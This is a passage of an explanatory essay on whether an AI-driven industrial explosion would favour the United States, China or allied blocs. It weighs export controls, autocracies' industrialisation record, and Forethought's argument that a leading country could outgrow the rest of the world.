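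China's rare earth controls worked faster than US chip controls because carmakers hold small stocks of magnets, whereas a data center can keep using its chips after sales stop. But the US controls should work for longer. A magnet factory funded partly by the US Defense Department's July 2025 investment in the mining company MP Materials is due to open in 2028, while copying ASML's chipmaking machines would take China much longer. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia sells millions.

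### Which countries each loop favours

Davidson and colleagues expect a software intelligence explosion to begin in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips and leading developers. If AI progress also required better chips, the United States would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it required far more chips, and therefore more mines, factories and power plants, China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules.

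A country could therefore be the first to develop advanced AI and still fall behind in industry, a possibility Forethought has also discussed. Suppose the United States automates its industry two years before China, but China's industrial base is 1.6 times as large. If both double their industry every year, China never catches up. But if slow approvals mean American industry doubles only every two years, China overtakes it within eight months of starting to automate.

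The case that the United States has the advantage begins with chips. China has 15% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 3 of the 20 gigawatts that AI servers use on average. On Binder's central estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker, that much computing power could do the work of about 33 million people, enough to start an industrial explosion despite chip controls. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, China's share could do the work of only 330,000 people, and chip controls would be decisive.

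Allies are another American advantage. Together, the United States, the eurozone and Japan account for 37% of world manufacturing, compared with China's 28%, and they make many of the best machine tools. This helps only if they cooperate. Robot installations also fell in 2025, by 19% in Japan and 11% in the European Union, according to Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

The United States also has more private capital. Stanford's *AI Index* counted $109 billion of private AI investment there in 2024, almost 12 times as much as in China, though this leaves out Chinese state funding. This money can pay suppliers to expand, but the additional machines will take time to build.

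A country with much better AI might rebuild its industry quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that physical infrastructure would become the main bottleneck after AI matched human abilities, but he expects a rapid transformation to overcome it. If American heavy industry started at a tenth of China's size and doubled every year, it would take 3.3 years to catch up. An AI lead of a year or two would therefore be enough only if better AI shortened the doubling time or allies supplied many of the first machines.

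### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, give three reasons why autocracies might industrialise faster. Autocrats rely on small elites, whom they can reward with subsidies and cheap loans for particular industries. Autocrats also worry more than democratic leaders about wars and revolts, so they have more reason to want steelworks and railways. They can also seize land and suppress protests that would delay a factory in a democracy.

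Gerring and colleagues tested this with data from most countries over 200 years, measuring industrialisation by railway freight, energy use, iron and steel production, and manufacturing value added. They concluded that industrialisation was one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage.

They also cite evidence that autocracies save and invest more, though it isn't entirely robust. In Binder's model of the transition, saving up to 50% of output instead of 30% makes the first doubling happen about a year sooner.

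But coercion can also produce useless industry. In China's Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, officials took people's pots and pans to make steel in backyard furnaces. Much of the steel was worthless, and the campaign helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions.

Faster industrialisation doesn't always mean faster growth. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* discusses research that found no clear growth penalty for autocracies in general, but slower growth in those where a single ruler holds most of the power. Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% in the long run.

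All this evidence comes from economies that needed human workers. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last, and that automation could weaken what helped democracies outperform dictatorships. One reason, according to Binder, is that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but a government with automated factories could do without both. Even a state with few people could then build a large arsenal.

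Authoritarian countries could plausibly have an advantage in the early years, when land, permits and investment would limit growth, but this is not inevitable. The United States expanded aircraft production 64-fold in five years while remaining a democracy, though it did so because of a world war.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. If every country grows at the same steady rate, this can't happen, because their shares stay the same. It could happen if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger. Forethought uses the equation

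Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the speed. The growth rate is then always proportional to output. In the table, one country starts with twice the output of the other, and k is 0.05.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2 | 99% |

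The equation gives infinite output after ten years, which is impossible, but the gap would become very large well before that.

Countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest.

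Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% of world output by leading in AI, based on its claim that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. That comparison is doubtful because the economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, which is only a threefold rise. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, it would reach only about half of the world total. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so a bloc could more plausibly reach 70% than a single country could.

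No bloc could easily cut itself off from trade, since none makes everything it needs. Forethought considers a scenario in which a sudden end to trade reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, and if output doubled every year, it would recover in 1.6 years. But the losses would probably be unequal. A bloc without enough refined minerals might be unable to build robots, while one without EUV machines could keep using its existing chips for years.

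Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. They could train their models on the outputs of the leader's AI, or buy the leader's robots and take them apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the new industry would then be in Germany.

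One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems replaced the human researchers, because there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough lead and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This reply addresses the problem of spies better than the problem of exports.

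A leader's advantage also depends on how fast economies grow. If followers always stay one year behind, the leader has twice their output when economies double every year, but about 4,000 times their output when economies double every month. Imitation would therefore limit a leader's advantage much more in the early years, when growth is slower, than later.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop others from copying it. In the most likely version, a group of democracies extends today's chip controls. Its members might hesitate, because a majority of the group could later exclude the rest in the same way. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent this.

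A leading country confined to Earth would eventually reach physical limits, and others could then catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could make its lead permanent.
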